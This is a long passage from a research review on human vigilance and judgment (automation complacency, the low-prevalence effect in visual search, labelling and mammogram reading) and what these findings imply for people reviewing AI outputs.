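Each of these experiments also used one kind of signal, such as a longer line or a louder tone, and observers knew what to look for. Faults in code or text are more varied, and some can be new to the reviewer. She may miss one because she doesn't know the library involved, however alert she is. She can also learn, as the people averaging numbers apparently did within 12 minutes, and over months that learning could outweigh any loss within a session. Watches of two hours or less cannot show whether it does.

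The rise in the threshold seems the finding most likely to carry over, because it appeared across sounds, lights and words and has a plausible explanation that does not depend on the display. Someone who expects many faults and finds few will probably start to demand more evidence. But the threshold may not always rise, since people in the number-averaging study had a stated dividing line and kept to it.

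## Operators monitoring reliable automation

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves. On a modern flight deck, an automated system catches most problems, and the pilot mainly has to notice the ones it misses. Reviewers of AI outputs are in a similar position. As the system improves, the person has fewer problems to find and less reason to keep looking.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the simulated engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those. Its reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for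 some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, people in the constant-reliability condition were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people in the variable-reliability condition. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

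Tiredness alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time. Lost sensitivity is also unlikely, since people with no other task had no trouble recognising a failed gauge. A higher threshold is harder to rule out, because a modest shift would not have shown up in the single-task version if the failures were obvious enough. But the simplest explanation is that busy people with steady automation were looking elsewhere, so their misses were more like lapses of attention than errors of judgment.

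### Complacent, or sensibly busy

Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced "complacency". Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later defined the term, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* restates their definition. Under it, a person is complacent if she is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result. The same paper notes that researchers have often inferred complacency from a missed or slow detection. That shows poor performance, but it doesn't establish that the person checked less often than she should have.

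Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000. They argued that a miss does not prove complacency, because someone who checks a reliable source only as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they add that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

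A small calculation shows how much an ideal operator can miss. Suppose she glances at the gauges at irregular moments, r times a second on average, and always recognises a failure if she looks while it is showing. If each failure shows for D seconds, she misses a share e^(−rD) of them. Each glance costs her k, because the aircraft drifts while she looks away. Each miss costs M, and the automation lets through λ failures a second. Her total cost per second is

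kr + λM e^(−rD)

and it is lowest when the share she misses is

e^(−rD) = k / (λMD)

Since λ, the failure rate, is in the denominator, the share of failures that the operator should miss rises as the automation improves. Suppose a failure is visible for 10 seconds and the penalty for a miss is 150 times the penalty for a glance. With 12 failures an hour, she should look about every 6 seconds on average, and she will miss 20% of them. With only 3 an hour, she should look about every 45 seconds on average, and she will miss 80%. In both cases she misses 2.4 failures an hour. If there are fewer than 2.4 failures an hour, she does best by not looking at all.

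Her hit rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, and by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition she has not been complacent for a moment.

Some of the evidence fits this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked manually. An ideal operator would show the same pattern, because even a poor aid leaves fewer problems to find than no aid. The advantage of variable reliability also makes some sense, because a person who has seen the automation get worse has a reason to keep checking it.

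The results for people whose automation was constantly poor are harder to explain. They had more malfunctions to catch than the variable group, whose automation was poor only half the time, so checking should have been more worthwhile for them. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the worse detection to constant reliability, whether high or low. If people were adjusting to anything, it may have been to how predictable the automation was, which does not reliably indicate how often it fails.

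The dispute also matters outside the laboratory, because investigators tend to use the word "complacency" after something has gone wrong. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", present in 75% of them. Aerossurance also raises the possibility that this was a convenient label. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a team had walked back along a line open to trains without incident, assumed they could do it again after lunch, and later agreed that they had been complacent. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, would ask instead whether people failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In the calculation above, failing to see the risk is a mistaken estimate of λ, and accepting it is a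 low value for M.

### What a gaze record would have to show

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, a researcher needs to know where the operator was looking when each failure appeared and how often she had been checking that gauge. If she looked at a failed gauge and did nothing, she either did not recognise the failure or wanted more evidence. If she never looked, the researcher must judge whether she had been checking often enough.

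Judging whether an operator checks too rarely requires a standard that a gaze record does not contain. The researcher has to work out in advance how often a well-informed operator would look, given how often the automation fails, how long a failure stays visible and how valuable the other tasks are. The operator also needs enough experience to know the failure rate. Someone who checks too rarely in her first ten minutes may, by chance, have seen few failures so far.

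Later eye-tracking work has measured where people look, but has not necessarily set a standard for how often they should look. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* analyses an experiment in which 40 students steered with a joystick, handled communications and watched four gauges with the help of a warning system that was 70% reliable. It measures how their gaze moved between parts of the display. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the steering, which can show whether busier people scan differently, but not whether anyone looked less often than they should have with a 70% reliable aid.

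A more decisive experiment would give different people automation of different but constant reliability, and pay them known amounts for steering well and for catching failures. If people with a poor aid checked it no more often than people with a good one, that would be evidence against the optimal-sampling account. If people checked at the calculated optimal rate, it would be wrong to attribute their misses to complacency.

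### The same mark under two labels

Reviewers of AI outputs usually deal with one item at a time, so they choose how much weight to give to what the system has already decided, rather than when to check a gauge. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether that weight depends on who the reviewer thinks made the decision.

Researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each of them one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh scenario, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient scenario, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had, then asked the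 teachers for their own marks.

In the harsh scenario, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.59 points from it under the AI label, a gap 0.20 points (about 14%) larger. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. In the lenient scenario, the gaps were larger (1.94 points under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label), but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

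Because the work and the mark were identical, the AI label cannot have made the error harder to see. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of teachers' beliefs about the source. Those beliefs could have made teachers more reluctant to overrule a mark they could see was wrong, which would be a higher threshold. The beliefs could also have made some teachers less inclined to count the answers, which would be a lapse. The size of the remaining gap does not distinguish between these explanations.

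The gap widened in only one scenario, whereas a general tendency to trust AI would have widened it in both. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou told Monash Business School. The paper's analysis of the teachers' opinions supports this explanation, attributing about 73% of the effect in the harsh scenario to how able they thought the grader was. But the teachers gave these opinions after they had marked the work, and on average they rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both scenarios. That makes it hard to accept that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent.

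The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between some of these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′ and c. Including students who deserved a 5 would provide one. If teachers also left those marks alone more often under the AI label, a higher threshold or more lapses would be the likely cause. Each teacher marked one piece of work, so the study shows that a label can affect a single decision, but not whether its influence grows over time.

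### How well people judge AI advice to begin with

Reviewers can lose sensitivity only if they have some to begin with. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how well people distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

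People's own judgment conflicted with the AI advice in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit. This report instead treats wrong advice as the signal and rejecting advice as flagging it, so the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. When people disagreed with the advice, they were only a little better than chance at telling whether it was wrong, and they strongly favoured their own view.

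With so little sensitivity, even a total loss would be easy to overlook. If d′ fell from 0.43 to zero and c stayed the same, the hit rate would fall from 80% to about 73%. Raising c by half a unit, with no loss of sensitivity, would lower the hit rate from 80% to about 63%.

These people rejected too much good advice to look complacent, but the figures leave out cases where the person and the AI system made the same mistake. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change their minds when the advice agrees with them, so all of these shared errors get through. Under that assumption, people rejected roughly 45% of all wrong advice and 18% of all correct advice. This gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.5, indicating a lean towards approval. The same decisions can therefore make people look stubborn if one counts only the disagreements, or credulous if one counts every case.

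It also matters whether people give their own answer before they see the AI system's. In the deepfake and rearrest studies they did, so they had an answer to defend. A person reviewing a finished output often has no answer of her own yet.

Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad in the four datasets that included explanations from the AI system. They had more success with a procedure in which a person and the AI system judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI advice, settles any disagreement. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the advice. The procedure gained accuracy by accepting more of the AI system's correct answers, but it also let more errors through. The second person sided against wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people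 who received the advice directly. An organisation that keeps human reviewers mainly to catch rare, serious faults might reasonably prefer to show them the advice, even though this is less accurate on average.

### Paying for a rare catch

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, treat the problem as one of pay. Careful review takes effort, and when the AI system is nearly always right, most of that effort changes nothing. According to Wharton's summary, the pay needed to keep people reviewing consistently therefore rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may respond by delaying a better system, doing without human review, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

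Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the result. In their model, the AI system is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches the error with a probability that increases with e. The employer cannot observe effort and pays for accurate final outputs. Suppose that the chance of catching an error is simply e, that effort costs the reviewer ½e² per item, and that she earns R for each correct output. Her expected pay is then

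R(1 − p + pe)

More effort increases her pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e. She stops where the two are equal, so her effort is Rp. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Her effort costs her only 0.125 per item in all three cases. The employer pays nearly all the money for outputs that would have been correct even if she had approved them unread.

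Spot checks do not avoid the problem if pay still depends only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that under any such scheme, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero, although better-designed schemes may slow that growth.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch seeded faults, which are errors the employer deliberately puts into the AI system's output. If 5% of items contain a seeded fault and each catch earns a bonus of 10, the reviewer in the example again chooses to catch half the errors, however rare the natural ones are. Her expected bonus is 0.25 per item. This works only if she can't tell seeded faults from natural errors, a difficulty that Yin and colleagues raise themselves. Their reviewers must also supply the right answer to earn the bonus. If reviewers could only approve or object, they could collect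 every bonus by objecting to everything, unless false alarms were penalised.

The theory assumes that reviewers know how often the AI system errs and care only about pay and effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by modelling workers who misjudge the system's capability and choose their effort accordingly. The second assumption is doubtful for doctors or engineers who take pride in their work, though according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

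The argument also makes complacency harder to define, because how often a reviewer should check, like the best flagging threshold, depends on whose losses are counted. Researchers could not determine whose losses to count even from a perfect record of the reviewer's eye movements.

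## Baggage screeners and image labellers: what rare targets do to judgment

People who search images such as X-rays of suitcases miss many more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A person steering the simulated aircraft could miss a failed gauge by looking elsewhere at the wrong moment, but a suitcase image stays on the screen until the screener decides, so looking away briefly doesn't make her miss the target. The effect matters for AI review because faults become rarer as AI systems improve.

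### Searching for rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that may turn up in only a few cases per thousand. Experimenters can't ask radiologists to read thousands of scans in an afternoon, so in 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested non-experts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review from Wolfe's group, describes how participants looked for tools in cluttered, overlapping images that imitated X-rays. The researchers collected 2,000 trials with tools in 2% of the images and a few hundred with tools in half of them. When tools were rare, participants missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the 2005 miss rates as 7% at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence.

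A higher threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms. Wolfe and Van Wert later found that the shift reverses when nearly every image contains a target. People then miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms, which fatigue would not explain.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, all of which reported sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) or gave enough data to calculate them. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one. Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant. The size of the threshold shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140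 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer in that work only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six, so most of the missed tumours were visible.

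Evans and colleagues report only error rates. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, not a significant difference. From the pooled rates, d′ is about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the session, and c is about 0.16 and −0.28. With only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic, the gap in d′ could easily be due to chance, while the gap in c is less likely to be. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the session sent no woman for further tests, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report a possible cancer.

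People can also miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones within the same task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Hit rates alone don't show whether players wanted more evidence for the rarest items or had stopped looking for them. But these results suggest that a reviewer could keep catching invented citations, which appear every week, while missing a kind of error that appears once a year.

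### Giving up sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert argued in 2010 that the higher threshold was only part of the explanation. In their account, a searcher has two thresholds. The first, which corresponds to the flagging threshold, is how much evidence she needs before calling something a target. The second, the quitting threshold, determines how long she searches before answering "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

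In eye-tracking research, searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also answer "absent" faster.

People seem to learn when to quit searching partly from how long their successful searches take. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted targets into displays while people were searching them, to control how soon a target could be found. People inspected fewer objects before answering "absent" when targets appeared after two seconds than when they appeared after four. In one experiment, their "absent" answers were over three seconds (25%) faster than in a version without the manipulation. Similarly, a reviewer who finds most faults in the opening lines of an output might learn to stop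 there, even though there are other faults further down.

Suppose a reviewer gets 12-paragraph reports written by an AI system. A faulty report has one bad paragraph, which is equally likely to be in any position. She objects to 95% of the bad paragraphs she reads and wrongly objects to 1% of the sound ones. If she reads every paragraph, she flags about 96% of faulty reports and 11% of sound ones. If she reads only the first six and approves the report unless she has objected to one of them, she flags about 51% of faulty reports and 6% of sound ones.

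Her calculated d′ falls from 2.9 before the change to 1.6 after it, while c rises from about −0.2 to 0.8. A threshold shift alone would not have changed d′. Her false alarms also roughly halved, whereas a loss of ability alone, with c unchanged, would have raised them. Yet she judges the paragraphs she does read as well as before and needs the same evidence to object to them.

These figures resemble those of a reviewer who approves half her reports unread, but the two reviewers miss different faults. The reviewer who skims still catches 95% of the faults in the first half of each report but misses nearly all those in the second half, however blatant. The reviewer who skips whole reports misses faults equally often in both halves. A manager can therefore tell skimming from skipping if she knows where each fault was, but not from the overall hit rate alone.

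If rarity makes people stop early, measured sensitivity should fall, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall. Early stopping may have only a small effect in most of the tasks they combined. Their measurement could also have hidden a loss. When an observer made no false alarms, they replaced the zero with half a false alarm, as many vigilance researchers do. A block with rare targets contains many more empty images, so this correction produces a lower false-alarm rate there. For example, the rate is 0.5% with 100 empty images but 0.05% with 1,000. That difference adds about 0.7 to d′ even if the observer has not improved.

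The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much in bags with weapons as in harmless bags. If some weapons are obvious and others almost invisible, the evidence probably varies more in bags with weapons. A stricter threshold then raises the calculated d′ even when the observer's ability is constant, so it could also hide a loss of sensitivity.

### Thinking about something else

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, proposed mind wandering as another cause of misses. They had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

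People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and the increase was larger in the low-prevalence group. That group also reported more mind wandering, at least on trials with a target. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence often did not improve their predictions. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much, but probably not all, of the low-prevalence effect.

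The experiment may overstate the share of the effect that comes from lost sensitivity. Each person saw only one level of prevalence, and the models included a separate baseline for each person, which could have absorbed some of the effect of prevalence. People also received no feedback on their answers, and the threshold shift is usually smaller without feedback.

The effects of mind wandering also differed from what the other explanations would predict. It increased both misses and false alarms, whereas clicking "absent" by reflex would have reduced false alarms. It made correct "absent" answers slightly slower, whereas giving up early would have made them faster. Dewis and colleagues analysed accuracy and response times instead of d′, but the slower answers suggest that time on the page is an unreliable measure of AI review, because a reviewer may keep an output open for several minutes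 while thinking about something else.

### Expectations and feedback

Rarity seems to change the threshold largely by changing what people expect. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy after every trial. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so an attentive person learns to say "absent" more often.

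In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical professionals and novices looked for abnormal white blood cells without knowing how common they were. With feedback, both groups showed the low-prevalence effect, although it was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, they showed little or no effect. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity even makes people apply a category more broadly.

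Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that detection increased only with occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets out instead. Their 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained targets and were followed by feedback, much as airport systems insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The students then found more of the ordinary targets too. The researchers attributed the gain to better sensitivity,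 but false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. With so few false alarms, that conclusion is shaky for the same reasons as in the vigilance experiments.

Their later experiments give better evidence about the cause. When people had to find either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards shapes resembling the common extra target, without inspecting more items or changing their decision threshold. They had apparently learned from the extra targets where to look. A reviewer who sees many planted arithmetic errors might therefore get better at finding them but no better at finding security holes.

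### Labelling blood cells

Misses caused by rarity can also end up in AI systems, because companies train these systems on human labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where people classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or healthy ones.

In two earlier laboratory experiments, students judged whether cells were cancerous. In one, cancerous cells made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each block. In the other, all 57 students did blocks with 50% cancerous cells, and each also did blocks with either 10% or 90%. The students knew the proportion before each block and received no feedback during the main experiment. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Knowing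 that a target is rare can therefore be enough to produce this effect, even without feedback.

Epping and colleagues then took a majority vote of seven answers for each image. Voting reduced most errors, but at 10% prevalence it increased misses. If three people each have probability p of being right and judge independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.489, it is 0.484, so the harm looks slight. But an average hides differences between images. If 70% of people miss a particular cell, a majority of seven independent judges will miss it about 87% of the time. A company that sends each AI output to several reviewers and follows the majority would lose even more of the faults that most reviewers miss.

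The field experiment used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The analysis covered 290 people, each of whom judged at least 200 images at their own pace. Two thirds of the images had no label visible to the platform, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, which were used to give people feedback and rank them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some people and 50% for others. Within each group, some people answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

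With balanced feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. The two error rates became much closer. The experiment shows that changing a third of the queue can alter decisions about the rest. It doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the feedback images, half of which showed cancerous cells, also raised the share of cancerous cells across all images from 20% to 30%.

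The table gives approximate error rates for the unlabelled images when 20% of the feedback images were cancerous. For groups, the researchers averaged nine answers per image.

| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | Healthy cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, recalibrated probabilities | 58% | 3% |
| Groups, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
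| Groups, individually recalibrated probabilities | 55% | under 3% |
| Groups, recalibrated individually and then as a group | 9% | 3% |

Epping and colleagues report error rates but not d′ or c. The midpoints of the ranges in the first row give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. Asking for probabilities did little to reduce individual misses, but groups that gave probabilities missed many fewer cancerous cells than groups that gave yes/no answers, because an answer of 40% carries more information than a "no".

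Recalibration adjusts each stated probability p to a new value f, using the images with known answers:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = a ln[p / (1 − p)] + b

Changing b moves all the answers up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. This correction increased individual misses to 58%, which matches the miss rate of an ideal labeller aiming for the most correct answers. With a d′ of about 1.5 and 20% prevalence, that labeller would use a threshold of c ≈ 0.94 and miss 58% of the cancerous cells. The correction seems to have moved people close to the best threshold for accuracy, which is a poor threshold if missing cancer is worse than raising a false alarm.

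Averaging these cautious answers kept the group's estimates too low. About three quarters of the images to which one group gave an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Recalibrating the averages cut misses from about 55% to 9%. This second adjustment works by moving the cut-off. With a and b both equal to 2, for example, an average of 27% becomes 50%. As long as a is positive, the adjustment cannot change the order in which the group ranks the images, so it cannot make the group better at telling them apart. Most of the missed cells had therefore already received higher probabilities than most healthy ones, and the group had been using the wrong threshold.

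The researchers trained image-recognition models on the different sets of group labels and tested them against the true answers. Models trained on yes/no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Models trained on labels from the balanced feedback condition had fewer misses and slightly more false alarms. Within the 20% condition, models trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. All the models gave less well-calibrated probabilities than the labels they had learned from, so the models still needed checking even when the labels had been corrected.

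### When AI faults become rarer

These findings imply that a reviewer's threshold should rise as an AI system improves, even if she is rested and conscientious. If a bad software release made faults common again, her threshold should fall once she noticed, which fatigue would not explain. Both changes are still predictions, because the experiments compared fixed levels of prevalence and did not follow people over months as an AI system improved.

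Telling reviewers promptly whether each decision was right could make them even less willing to flag faults. If 98% of outputs are sound, most of this feedback will confirm that they were right to approve. Lowering their threshold for flagging requires feedback that emphasises misses or includes a higher proportion of faults than the ordinary queue.

Seeing an AI fail may make people better at catching later defects, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and without false-alarm data the study cannot show whether people lowered their threshold or read more carefully for a short time.

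Lowering the threshold also raises more false alarms, and the number for each extra fault caught grows as faults become rarer. Suppose reviewers have the same d′ as the individual labellers, about 1.5, and balanced feedback moves c from 0.4 to zero. Their hit rate would rise from about 63% to 77%, and their false-alarm rate from about 13% to 23%. In 1,000 outputs with 200 faults, they would catch about 29 more faults and raise about 85 more false alarms. With only 20 faults, they would catch about three more and raise just over 100 more false alarms. An employer might accept that trade-off if the faults could kill someone, but probably not if they were typing errors.

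## Mammogram readers and endoscopists: professionals over a session and over months

Most people in the experiments so far were volunteers who could miss a target without harming anyone. Two bodies of research cover trained professionals checking real patients for cancer or growths that may become cancer. One tracks readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) through a working session. The other compares endoscopists, who inspect the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics adopted AI.

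Neither group was reviewing AI outputs. The mammogram readers had no AI, so that research concerns how expert judgment drifts within hours. The main comparison of the endoscopists covers only procedures they did without AI, and it concerns whether months of working with AI weaken their unaided performance.

### Reading in reverse order

In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually work through a batch in the same order. If readers miss more cancers as they go on, both will be most likely to miss them in the women at the end of the batch.

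Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the second reader read each batch in reverse order. Their trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Software randomly assigned each batch, with a median of 35 women, to be read by the two readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

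Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The recall rate and the rate of disagreement between readers hardly changed either.

A further analysis suggested that this was because readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, so the second reader had no drop in detection to offset. But over those 40 cases, the share of women that individual readers wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

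### Two hundred cases without a break

A batch of 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to show. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore joined each reader's consecutive batches. They followed the first reader's decisions for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. They also counted cancers found within three years of screening, which the readers may have missed.

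The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly, and most of the women no longer recalled did not have cancer. The researchers concluded that accuracy improved over a session, with no classic vigilance decrement.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Healthier women might have come later in the batches, but recalls fell whichever direction the readers worked through them. Faster, less cautious readers might have done the longest sessions, but recalls also fell when the researchers compared sessions of similar length.

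The lack of a significant change in the detection rate does not rule out a loss. In the supplement to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' accepted manuscript, the fitted rate falls by about 9%, from 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women at the start of a session to 6.4 at the 200th case. Relatively few sessions lasted that long, so the margin of error is wide, ranging from a slight rise to a fall of about 20%.

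Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but here sensitivity still means d′. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no change in d′ and a rise in c. About 1% of the women had a cancer that was found at screening or in the next three years. If that share was the same throughout a session, the study's fitted rates imply that d′ was about 2.3 at both the start and the 200th case, while c rose from 0.61 to 0.79. If the detection rate had stayed at 7.1 per 1,000 while recalls fell this far, d′ would have risen to about 2.5. The small fall in detection could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if readers became stricter without becoming less able.

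### The same drift in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists and reported a small decline in the hit rate. Their result is very similar to the English one in terms of d′ and c, although the decline in the hit rate makes the two seem to conflict.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
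|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, start of session | 70% | 4.0% | 2.28 | 0.61 |
| England, 200th case | 64% | 2.6% | 2.29 | 0.79 |
| Norway, 10th case | 89% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| Norway, 300th case | 82% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are not comparable between the two countries. Backmann and colleagues did not count cancers that both radiologists missed, which inflates the Norwegian hit rates. The English figures include some cancers that probably grew after the screening, which understates the English readers' hit rates. In Norway, a false alarm meant only that a radiologist had marked a healthy woman's images as possibly suspicious, and a discussion then decided whether to recall her. But in both countries, the threshold rose and sensitivity barely changed.

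In England, the false-alarm rate fell by about a third and the hit rate by only about a tenth. In Norway, they fell by 38% and 7%. More lapses alone would have lowered both rates by the same proportion.

Faster reading may have contributed, since searchers who expect to find nothing tend to stop early, but Backmann and colleagues estimated that reading time accounted for only 17% of the decline in cancers flagged. The English readers' recall rate also kept falling between the 20th and 40th cases, from 4.24% to 3.99%, while their reading time stayed at about 64 seconds.

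Whether the stricter threshold is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. By the English figures, a reader at the 200th case raises about 13.5 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women than at the start and finds about 0.65 fewer cancers, so roughly 21 false alarms are avoided for each additional cancer missed. Overall accuracy rises because almost all the women are healthy, but a health service that considers a missed cancer more than 21 times as bad as an unnecessary recall would prefer the readers' starting threshold. The second reader will catch some of the missed cancers, so the number missed in practice is probably lower.

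### Why the experts held up

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues are only partly fair in arguing that decades of laboratory research wrongly predicted what would happen in the clinic. Many of the watchkeeping experiments also found a rising threshold with little or no loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman's rule predicts a loss of sensitivity only when events come quickly, and these readers took about a minute per case.

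The clinic differed from the laboratory in ways that probably protected the hit rate. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment. The readers also chose their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners, whose performance declined over time at a high workload but showed little sign of decline at a low or medium one.

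Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and their centres review missed cancers every month. They have more reason to care about a miss than a student watching for flashes in an experiment, and they eventually learn about some of their mistakes.

Readers in the study were free to stop. A reader who felt tired at the 80th case could take a break, so those who reached the 200th may have been the ones who still felt alert. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who has to clear a fixed quota.

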